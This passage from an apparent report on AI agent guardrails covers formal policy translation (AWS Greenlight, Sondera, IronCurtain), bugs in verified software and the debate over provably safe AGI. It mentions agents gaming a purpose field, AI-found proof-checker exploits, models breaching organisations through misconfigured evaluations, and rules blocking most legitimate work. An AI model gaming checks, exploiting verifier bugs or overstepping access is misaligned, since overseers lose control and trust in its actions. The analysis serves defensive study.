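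Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with the rules in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under them. Unlike Tether's proofs, this result covers only sequences within the chosen length. It also assumes the labels are correct. When the paper appeared, they hadn't yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real tool calls.

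It is harder to decide whose labels to trust. A company can probably trust labels on tools it built itself. For outside tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification, and hope software will eventually check some labels against a tool's code. The office has no access to the bank's code, but it can compare each day's bank statement with the payment check's own record. This would reveal a mismatch only after the money had gone.

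## From human intentions to formal rules

A layer with accurate information about every action still enforces only the rules that somebody gave it. A proof that the agent always keeps those rules doesn't show that they are the right ones. What the company's owner wants is usually a mixture of habits, written procedures and things nobody has put into words, and the company has to translate it into formulas about accounts and amounts. A translator may change a rule's meaning, or nobody may think of a rule the company needs. Some harms also can't be detected from the facts available to the rules.

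### A wrong rule, a missing rule and a hidden fact

Suppose the manager writes, "Invoices over $1,000 need my approval." Let *i* be the invoice total, *a* the amount of the payment the agent now requests, and *m* the statement that the manager has approved it. A language model could turn her sentence into either of these rules:

> a ≤ 1,000 or m
>
> i ≤ 1,000 or m

The two rules give the same result whenever the agent pays an invoice in full. But if a supplier sends an invoice for $1,800, payable in two instalments of $900, the rule about *a* allows both payments without approval, while the rule about *i* requires approval for both. The manager meant the invoice total, so if the model chose the rule about *a*, it mistranslated her instruction.

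Suppose Hallam Paper sends its $640 invoice on Monday and a second copy, marked as a reminder, on Thursday. The agent pays both. Each payment goes to an approved account, is below $1,000 and keeps the weekly total under $5,000. The company has no rule against paying an invoice twice, because its bookkeeper never needed one. The payment check could easily enforce such a rule, since both copies have the same invoice number.

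Finally, suppose that Hallam Paper invoices $640 for paper and never delivers it. The account is right and the amount is normal. Write *x* for all the facts the payment check receives about a payment. The policy's decision depends only on those facts, so:

> if x(honest invoice) = x(fraudulent invoice), then the policy makes the same decision on both

An honest invoice could have produced the same facts, so any rule based on those facts that blocks this fraud would also block the honest invoice. Better translation or longer thought about those facts wouldn't help, so the company has to add a fact, such as the storeroom's record that the paper arrived, and require it before payment. The new rule works only if the person who signs for deliveries is honest and careful and the agent can't write the record itself.

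### From documents to rules in AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight, released as a preview in December 2026, covers the whole route from company documents to enforced rules. Based on the description in Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, the company could use it for the office agent roughly like this:

1. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default. The company chooses which to open, for example the mail service and the payment tool.
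2. The company selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the access the company has approved.
4. Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. The bookkeeper might notice that a new limit would have stopped last month's rent.
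5. People approve or reject the rules.
6. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, AWS's open-source sandbox for agents. These check each tool call outside the agent's harness, so that the agent can't change the rules.
7. Later, the company can supply records of the agent's recent activity. Greenlight proposes updates, which people again have to approve.

The drafting in step 2 is the weakest part. AWS advises customers to treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted actor. The model that drafts the rules deserves the same caution, especially if it reads logs of tool calls, which may contain text written by strangers. Past behaviour can also mislead the model. According to ITWeb, Greenlight infers rules from agents' past actions to capture unwritten practices. If the agent has paid for undelivered paper every Friday for a year, those payments will look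 like normal practice.

### What Greenlight can prove

ITWeb reports that when Garman introduced Greenlight, he said mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

The claim about breaking rules is reasonable for a formal rule if every action goes through the check and the checking program works correctly. AWS doesn't claim to have proved that Strands Box meets these conditions. In Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of AWS says that AWS has tested and fuzzed the sandbox's complex code, but that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". Reads and writes to files that the company has given the agent direct access to also don't go through the policy engine.

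The claim about misinterpretation holds only after the policy has been translated into a formal rule. A formal rule has one meaning, but the English sentence behind it may have several. For AgentCore's older policy feature, Amazon gives the example "Block all refunds from customers when the reimbursement amount is greater than $1,000". The limit could apply to each refund or to a customer's total. If it applies to each refund, the agent may refund the same customer $900 ten times. AWS also has a related service that uses formal logic to check statements in a model's answers. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of that service's results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

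Shawn Bice, an AWS vice president, was more careful than Garman in an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. He said the proof holds only for the policies and the system the customer has specified and modelled. Greenlight can flag conflicts between what the legal and finance departments want, but people have to resolve them.

Bice compared Greenlight's rules to those of chess, where the game itself determines how the pieces move. But a chess player can lose without making an illegal move. Unlike an office, chess also has a complete list of legal moves that everyone accepts and a board that both players can see in full.

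Bice's example of a rule for an airline's agent is that it must never leave a passenger stranded. Somebody has to define "stranded" before a program can enforce this rule. The layer could block a cancellation until the passenger has another booking, but the agent could still rebook the passenger for three days later unless the definition includes a maximum wait. If every flight is full, blocking the agent's actions cannot get the passenger a seat.

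### Sondera's translation of a clinical policy

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tests automatic translation on an 88-rule policy for an agent that reads and updates medical records. All three authors work for Sondera, which is developing a commercial product based on the method. The policy comes from an earlier study, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft the policy, extended it through a hazard analysis, and wrote checks by hand for 23 of the rules.

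In Sondera's translator, Gemini 3 Pro reads the policy, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions, and writes rules in Cedar. A program then checks for faulty syntax, unknown data fields, conflicts and rules that have no effect, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. Another language model judges whether the rules match the English. Only the program's checks are formal, and none of them compares a rule's meaning with the original sentence, although Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies formally verified.

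They report that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks, but they don't give a total. Their appendix contains 39 prohibitions, of which 19 cite the written policy and draw on 17 of its clauses. The other 20 come from the earlier study's server code, and Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed them separately because the policy text doesn't contain them. The claim of wider coverage is hard to verify. The 17 clauses can't be compared directly with the 23 checks, because one clause can include several of the 88 rules.

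Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through Cedar, including adversarial runs with prompts designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. The rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs that contained an attempt to write to a medical record. But they also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a write, or about 98%. If the rules could not distinguish attacks from ordinary writes and blocked both at that rate, they would still block all 99 about one time in ten. Sondera's press release (2026) describes the 99 as unsafe write attempts, although the paper counts runs that contain any write.

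Many of the blocks on ordinary runs are probably correct under the policy, which requires a user to confirm each write. The two rules about confirmation fired 416 times each, more than any others. In real use, an agent could respond to a refusal by asking the doctor to confirm, but a replay of old runs can't show whether it would. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage, not completed work, so nobody knows how much legitimate work their rules would prevent. They warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to switch off the protection entirely.

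Comments in the published rules show how difficult the translation was. The policy allows urgent orders, called "stat" in hospitals, if the user asks for them. An earlier version of one rule blocked them even then, and Sondera had to replace it. Other rules depend on doubtful facts:

- The policy allows access to patient data only for patient care. The rule checks whether the tool call's `purpose` field contains "patient care". The agent fills in this field, so an agent collecting records for a marketing campaign only has to write those two words.
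- A doctor must confirm an allergy check before the agent orders medication. The software establishes this by searching the user's messages for patterns based on words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". A message like "I haven't checked the allergies" might satisfy it.

Sondera left out other requirements, such as a ban on helping to identify patients from anonymous data, because no formula over tool calls could express them. Four of the policy's eight sections have no formal rules. Hong and colleagues also concluded that some requirements will still depend on a model's judgement.

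### Translation without a guarantee

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that some existing systems strictly enforce a formal policy but assume it is correct. Others translate English into a policy, typically by calling a language model whose output nobody validates. A company that combines the two will strictly enforce a policy that isn't guaranteed to be correct.

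The paper proposes mutual entailment as the standard for a correct translation. Let N be the instructions in natural language and P the formal policy. The standard requires:

> for every action in every state the system can reach, N allows the action if and only if P allows it

If P allows more than N, the agent can do something the owner wanted to forbid. If P allows less, the agent can't do its work. No program can check this condition directly, because English is ambiguous and someone has to interpret N first. Any automatic judge of what N allows will sometimes be wrong. The researchers therefore propose weaker goals, each of which is still an open problem:

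- Grounding: the company defines the facts and terms the policy depends on, such as which websites count as trusted and which data count as sensitive.
- Checkability: the company restricts how people write instructions, or how complex the policies can be, until comparing the two becomes reliable enough.
- Synthesis: the translator comes with a limit on how far the policy can differ from the instructions, and can update the policy as the task changes.

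This argument applies to people as well as language models. A programmer who translates the manager's sentence by hand can't prove that she understood it, and she might also confuse the invoice with the payment. Neither this paper nor Sondera's compares how often people and models make such mistakes. The argument is strongest against systems that write a new policy for each request, when nobody has time to review it. The researchers think agents need such policies because the agents' tasks keep changing. A fixed set of company rules, like those in Greenlight, is easier to review.

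IronCurtain, an open-source project by the security engineer Niels Provos, adds several checks to the translation. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain*, the user writes a "constitution" in plain English, and a language model compiles it into rules for each tool, using a library of verified building blocks. A generator then creates test cases to find gaps and contradictions, and a verifier compares the rules with the original intent. A judge refines the policy until it fits the spirit of the constitution as closely as possible. When the agent requests an action, the policy engine allows it, denies it or asks a person.

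These checks can't guarantee that the rules match the spirit of the English text, because judging that requires interpretation. If the same kind of model writes and judges the rules, it may misread a sentence the same way both times. IronCurtain limits the consequences of such errors by applying a few fixed rules before the translated ones. The fixed rules always block access to the constitution and the audit logs and reject unknown tools, so a bad translation can't let the agent rewrite its own constitution. Provos describes the project as early research.

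### Which checks catch which errors

The table shows what each check can find.

| Check | Mistranslated rule | Missing rule | Harm that the facts don't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction and vacuity checks | only if the mistake creates a conflict or a rule with no effect | no | no |
| Generated counterexamples | yes, if there is something to compare the rule with | sometimes | no |
| Round-trip translation | often, but it can miss small changes | rarely | no |
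| Replay of recorded calls | if the recordings include a case the rule gets wrong | only if the harm has happened before | no |
| Human review | often | sometimes | only by adding a new fact |

Two of Sondera's prohibitions show how a contradiction check may miss a problem. One forbids the priority "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. The other, copied from the server code, forbids every priority except "stat". Together, they prevent the agent from marking a doctor's order for a routine test as either "routine" or "stat". The rules are still logically consistent, because each has an effect and an order without a priority can pass both. Someone would need to know how hospitals work to see that the rules make no sense together.

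Counterexamples can be more useful. Suppose that two language models translate the manager's sentence about approval independently, and one refers to the payment while the other refers to the invoice. A solver can ask whether any request satisfies one rule and not the other:

> (a ≤ 1,000 or m) and not (i ≤ 1,000 or m)

The solver might return a payment of $900 on an invoice for $1,800, without approval. The manager only has to decide whether the agent should make this payment, which she can do without reading any logic. Her answer shows which translation is wrong. If both models had misread her in the same way, the solver would have found no difference.

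Generated test cases can also reveal a missing rule. A model that knows something about accounting might invent a case in which the same invoice arrives twice, but it is less likely to do so if it works only from the company's document. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (AWS, 2025) describes how AWS's related service for checking answers generates its tests from the document behind the rules. If that document doesn't mention duplicate invoices, the tests probably won't either.

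In a round-trip translation, another model turns the formal rule back into English without seeing the original. If the translator had dropped the need for approval, the manager would notice at once. But the rule about *a* would come back as "Payments over $1,000 need the manager's approval". The only change in meaning is from "invoices" to "payments", and she might easily miss it.

A person who compares each rule with its source can catch many mistranslations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes how the company's answer-checking service helps by linking rules to the passages they came from. The rules can be hard to read, though. Brooker acknowledges that policies in Dogwood, the language Strands Box uses, can look hard to read and write, but he says the best coding agents already write them well. There may also be too many rules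 to review by hand. Help Net Security reports that LoanLogics, an early Greenlight user that makes mortgage-auditing software, wants to check its agents against thousands of lending policies. At five minutes per rule, one person would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to review 2,000 rules.

Reviewers also need a way to find missing rules. A bookkeeper who knows the business may ask about duplicate invoices, and a hazard analysis like the one Doshi and colleagues propose makes the search more systematic. Sondera's policy allows everything by default, so a forgotten prohibition lets the action through. Greenlight denies everything by default, and people soon notice a forgotten permission because it stops the agent's work. But even with that default, if the company permits payments and forgets to exclude duplicates, the duplicates go through unnoticed until someone checks the accounts.

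Customers should also test the result independently if one provider supplies most of the system. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, makes this point about AWS in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). For the office agent, the bookkeeper could write 20 test payments, including a duplicate and an instalment, and note the decision she expects for each. She should do this before she reads the generated rules, so that they don't influence her answers, and then compare her answers with the layer's decisions.

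A rule may limit the size of a harm it can't detect. The payment check can't detect that paper never arrived, but it allows at most $5,000 in payments a week. If the company counts its stock every four weeks and stops paying when something is missing, it can lose at most $20,000 between two counts. The check can add up payments, but it has no similar way to add up the damage from misleading or tactless emails. Limiting the number of emails helps a little, but one to the wrong customer may be enough to cause serious harm, so the company has to decide which messages a person should read before the agent sends them.

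## How verified software has failed

A company can have the right rules and a correct proof and still suffer the harm those rules were meant to prevent if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Researchers have found such failures in compilers, distributed systems, Wi-Fi, cryptographic libraries and a proof assistant. The faults lay mostly in specifications, unverified code, verification tools or hardware, and very rarely in code that a completed proof covered.

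### One verified compiler among eleven

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates does what the source program prescribes. In 2011 the proof covered the middle stages, which translate and optimize the program step by step, but not all of the front end, which reads the program's text.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues presented Csmith, a program they wrote to test C compilers. Csmith generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, much as AWS does with Cedar's two versions.

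Researchers who tested C compilers for three years reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. That includes CompCert, a formally verified compiler, which had 11 of the bugs according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). CompCert's wrong code came from parts that its proof did not cover. Another fault lay in the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an invalid instruction, though the assembler rejected it.

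Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which the researchers could find no wrong-code bugs. They had spent about six years of processor time trying, according to the passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

The testing of CompCert is probably the best evidence in favour of verification, because the same tool tested verified and unverified parts of the same compiler. A comparison with other compilers is less clear, since CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC and so has fewer opportunities for mistakes.

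### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs a service on several computers so that it survives when one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to agree on their data, and such protocols are hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

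| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
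| Protocol | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code generated from the verified program itself. A server ran out of memory while building a long list of missing entries to send to another server. The proof did not cover how much memory the program needs.

IronFleet's server discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the function by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap, that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee, and that the application using the server could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to clarify this. The researchers still count it as a bug, because most users would expect the guarantee. The office could test its own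 specification the same way, by disabling the rule against paying an invoice twice and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the rule.

The fault in the build program was potentially worse. The program started the verifier but read only the first message about the result, so it missed a second one about the prover crashing. IronFleet's download included a prover with incompatible libraries, which could cause this crash. A developer could then get a "verified" program that violated its specification. Across the three systems, the researchers found no critical fault in the part of the tools that does the logical reasoning.

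The study lasted more than eight months and included a specific search for protocol bugs, but found none in the verified systems. One year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 12, with at least one in each system. The results differ because a verified component can break a proved property only if a mistake in the code coincides with a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, while a single mistake is enough in the unverified code around it.

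Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. In a mailing list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) also objected because he wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study did not measure costs, so its results can't be used to determine this.

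### Two true theorems about Wi-Fi

WPA2, a security standard for Wi-Fi, begins each connection with a handshake in which a device and a router agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. A separate proof showed that the encryption keeps messages secret, as long as it never reuses a packet number with the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens nevertheless found a serious flaw in WPA2.

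A handshake message can get lost, so a device has to accept a second copy. When the copy arrived, many devices reinstalled the same key, which reset their packet numbers to the starting value. They then encrypted new packets with numbers they had already used.

The encryption combines each message *m* with a stream of bits *s* that depends only on the key *k* and the packet number *n*. If ⊕ means adding bits without carrying, the encrypted message is *c* = *m* ⊕ *s*(*k*, *n*). When two messages share a key and a number, the stream cancels out:

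> c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Anyone who knows one of the two messages can then work out the other.

Both theorems remained true, since the key never leaked and the encryption theorem did not apply once its condition about packet numbers failed. The handshake proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so they could not show that the device installs it only once. The fault was in the specification, where one proof ended and the other began. A company that combines a verified kernel, a verified policy engine and a verified payment check must show that each provides what the next one relies on.

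### Processors that guess

A proof about a program uses a model of the processor. The model normally describes the result of each instruction, but not how long it takes or what happens inside the processor meanwhile. Spectre, a family of flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, depends on both omissions. Take a program with this step:

> if i < 10, read entry i of the table

In the model, the program never reads past the end of a ten-entry table. A real processor may have to wait for the value of the index *i*, and to save time it guesses that *i* is within the table and reads ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the result, but the read has already changed the contents of the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. This affects how quickly later reads finish, so another program that times them may be able to infer the discarded value.

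The program follows its logic exactly, so a proof about that logic can't rule out the leak. The processor also works as designed. The fault lies in the assumption that the model includes every way for information to escape, and seL4's confidentiality proof relies on the same assumption.

To reduce the problem, seL4's researchers have developed time protection, which Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed in 2019. Ordinary memory protection stops one program from reading another's data. Time protection is meant to stop one program's activity from affecting another's speed. The kernel does this in three ways:

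- It divides the large shared caches, so that each group of programs has its own part, and gives each group its own copy of the kernel.
- When it switches to another group, it clears the hardware it can't divide, such as the small caches in each processor core and the records the processor uses for guessing.
- It makes every switch take the same time, because clearing a cache takes longer after some programs than after others.

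The processor still makes wrong guesses, but programs in other groups can no longer read the traces. This works only if the processor has instructions to clear all the relevant hardware, which many processors lack. It also can't prevent programs on different cores from slowing each other down when they compete for the connection to main memory. If the company is worried about its banking credentials, it can run the payment check on a separate small computer that shares no cache with the agent.

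### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library with both verified and unverified parts. In December 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) described a fault in unverified code that substitutes for an instruction some Arm processors lack. This code passed on the wrong arguments, so libcrux could produce incorrect shared keys and invalid signatures on those processors.

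In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, published more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code, and said one was his own mistake. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

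Kobeissi's firm answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen. It reports three mistakes in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. One mistake concerns rounding. ML-KEM stores some numbers in a compressed form with *d* bits. To decompress a number *x*, a program has to divide 3329*x* by 2^*d* and round to the nearest whole number. Since computers round down when they divide whole numbers, the program first adds half the divisor:

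> correct: (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down
>
> specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2^d, rounded down

The number 1664 is right for compression because it is about half of the divisor, 3329. In decompression it gives wrong results. For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

The program that users run had the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them. The same happened with a lemma that all numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing this lemma as fully verified. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification.

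None of these three mistakes made libcrux compute anything wrong, but they meant that users had less evidence for its correctness than the documentation claimed. Two were in the specification. The third, the false lemma, went undetected because of how the developers had set up their tools.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic software by June, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for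 the verifier.

Cryspen has fixed some of the faults, and its security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi. Both firms have a commercial interest, since one develops verified cryptography and the other sells audits of it, but anyone can check the rounding error with a calculator.

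A proof about a component does not cover its configuration, which can cause failures when the software is in use. For example, Anthropic attributed its models' breaches of three organisations, disclosed in July 2026, to misconfigured evaluations.

### A compression library and the code beneath it

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a library for compressing files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is:

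> for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is a strong statement about files that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker sends other files, and this theorem does not cover them.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of a library verified in Lean. Its author gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up early. Over roughly 19 hours, the agent ran the library about 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found two bugs.

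One bug was in the part that reads archive files, about which no theorems had been proved. If an archive listed an enormous size for a file, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, a layer of C++ code that every running Lean program needs. To reserve memory for *n* bytes of data, the runtime calculated 24 + *n*. For an extremely large *n*, the sum overflowed, as in the office's first payment rule, and the runtime reserved far too little memory.

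Lean's developers fixed the runtime on 14 April. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), they also added checks to related calculations, so that a future overflow would stop the program instead of corrupting its memory. The fault matters for agents because Tether's policy engine relies on the same runtime.

### Faults in the proof checker

People who let language models write proofs rely on a proof checker to reject mistakes. In July 2026, Lean's checker accepted a false proof. It was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's trusted core, called the kernel (unrelated to operating system kernels). The kernel failed to check some parts of one kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement, true or false.

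In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, says that Lean's logic is sound and that the fault was a programming mistake, which the team fixed within an hour of the report. Only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's usual checks, could trigger it. A mathematician is unlikely to do that by accident, but an AI system under pressure to deliver a finished proof might do it without anyone intending it.

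The usual precaution is to run a second, independent checker. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative. That version didn't have the kernel's bug but had a different one, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believes the combination was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Using two checkers is still much safer than using one. An AI system at OpenAI later found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

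Faults outside a proof checker's kernel can also let bad proofs through. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean accepted a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The security firm found the bug with GPT-5.6 and stresses that it was not in the kernel.

The developers' longer-term answer is to verify the checkers too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October that Lean includes con-leche, a kernel written in Lean and proved consistent, which means it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where de Moura expects most of the remaining faults to be.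 His colleagues have also written a Rust version, because the same fault is very unlikely to exist in both languages' tools. Developers can recheck existing proofs with all these kernels in one command, and AWS could do this for its theorems about Cedar.

### Fewer faults in named places

Defenders of verification accept most of these cases and say they show where to look for bugs. Bhargavan argues that a proof removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. His main example is HACL*, an older verified library whose code is in Firefox and Linux. It has about 135,000 lines generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect it to different machines. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the connecting code. Bhargavan helped write HACL*,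 so this count is not independent. If it is right, reviewers can concentrate on the specifications and the connecting code, which is about 1.3% of the total code.

Fonseca and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the 16 bugs they found. The bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, which typically amount to a few hundred lines. Tests aimed at these places could detect 13 of the 16. None of the bugs were in the operating system or the core of the verifier.

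The argument depends on developers publishing an accurate list of what they haven't proved, which was the central issue in the libcrux dispute. An attacker can also read the list, and may need to find only one fault. Security layers for agents also have unproved parts, such as Tether's translation of system calls. Before the office lets the agent pay anyone, it can test the equivalent code in its own system, which reads each payment request, loads the policy and sends the order to the bank.

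## Physical and social harm: the dispute over provable safety

The office's theorems cover payments, files and messages, which a computer can record exactly. Some researchers want proofs that also cover injuries, epidemics and other harm outside the computer. The layer would have to predict how an action will affect people before allowing it, and critics doubt that anyone can describe the world well enough to make that prediction.

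### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known version of this idea is Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

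In the simplest case, let W(*a*) be the set of outcomes that the world model considers possible after an action *a*, and S the set of acceptable outcomes. The verifier approves the action if

> W(a) ⊆ S

People are safe only if the actual outcome also lies in W(*a*), which is a claim about the world that the verifier can't prove. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. For example, they suggest that the model allow each person a range of behaviour, all of which the verifier would check, because a model that predicted exactly what a person will do would be as hard to build as a general AI.

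They grade each part by the safety it would provide. The levels for world models range from no model, through a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. The levels for verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Only the top three of the 11 verifier levels count as strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for *n* steps in the model. It then does so in reality with probability at least

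> (1 − ε)^n

Garman's estimate for agents on long tasks used the same formula. Under that formula, even a small ε ruins the guarantee over many steps, and somebody has to justify the value of ε by observation.

Proponents of provable safety also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to support a guarantee. But the AI's own model may be one that no person can check. A guarantee also has to cover every plan that could work, while an attacker needs only one. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them.

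Their example of progress is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of mathematical models but weaker evidence for the value of proofs, because engineers combine their models with measured strengths of steel and generous safety margins.

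### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They propose "provable contracts", rules built into secure hardware that checks a proof before it allows a physical action. Without a proof of safety, a drone wouldn't fly, a chip wouldn't run a program and a DNA synthesiser wouldn't operate. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, ordered its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone, such contracts could stop them at every stage. AI systems could write the programs and proofs but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

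Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code. A neural network would learn a task, and other tools would extract what it had learned in a form that a verifier can check. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, converted it automatically into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly. Unlike "safe for humans", addition has a specification that everyone accepts.

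The argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. If a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. This is correct in principle for a completely described computer with finitely many states, though the proof may be too long for anyone to find. In the physical world, whether the conclusion holds depends on the axioms. If the axioms for a robot arm leave out its brakes, nobody can prove that the arm stops in time, even if its brakes are excellent, because an arm with bad brakes would satisfy the same axioms. A missing proof may mean only that somebody left out an assumption.

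Tegmark also wants to make AGI illegal unless its developers provide at least quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to the ban on selling drugs without figures on how many people will suffer side effects. But drug companies get those figures from trials on patients. The comparison supports a legal duty to provide numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers have to come from proofs.

### Is containment undecidable?

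Alfonseca and colleagues concluded the opposite, that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a superintelligent AI never does anything unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of their argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Applied to safety, the theorem means that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, because such a procedure could also tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible. The same argument applies to policies that can run any program and to the spread of access rights. Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence might run any program as part of its work, so nobody could guarantee its safety.

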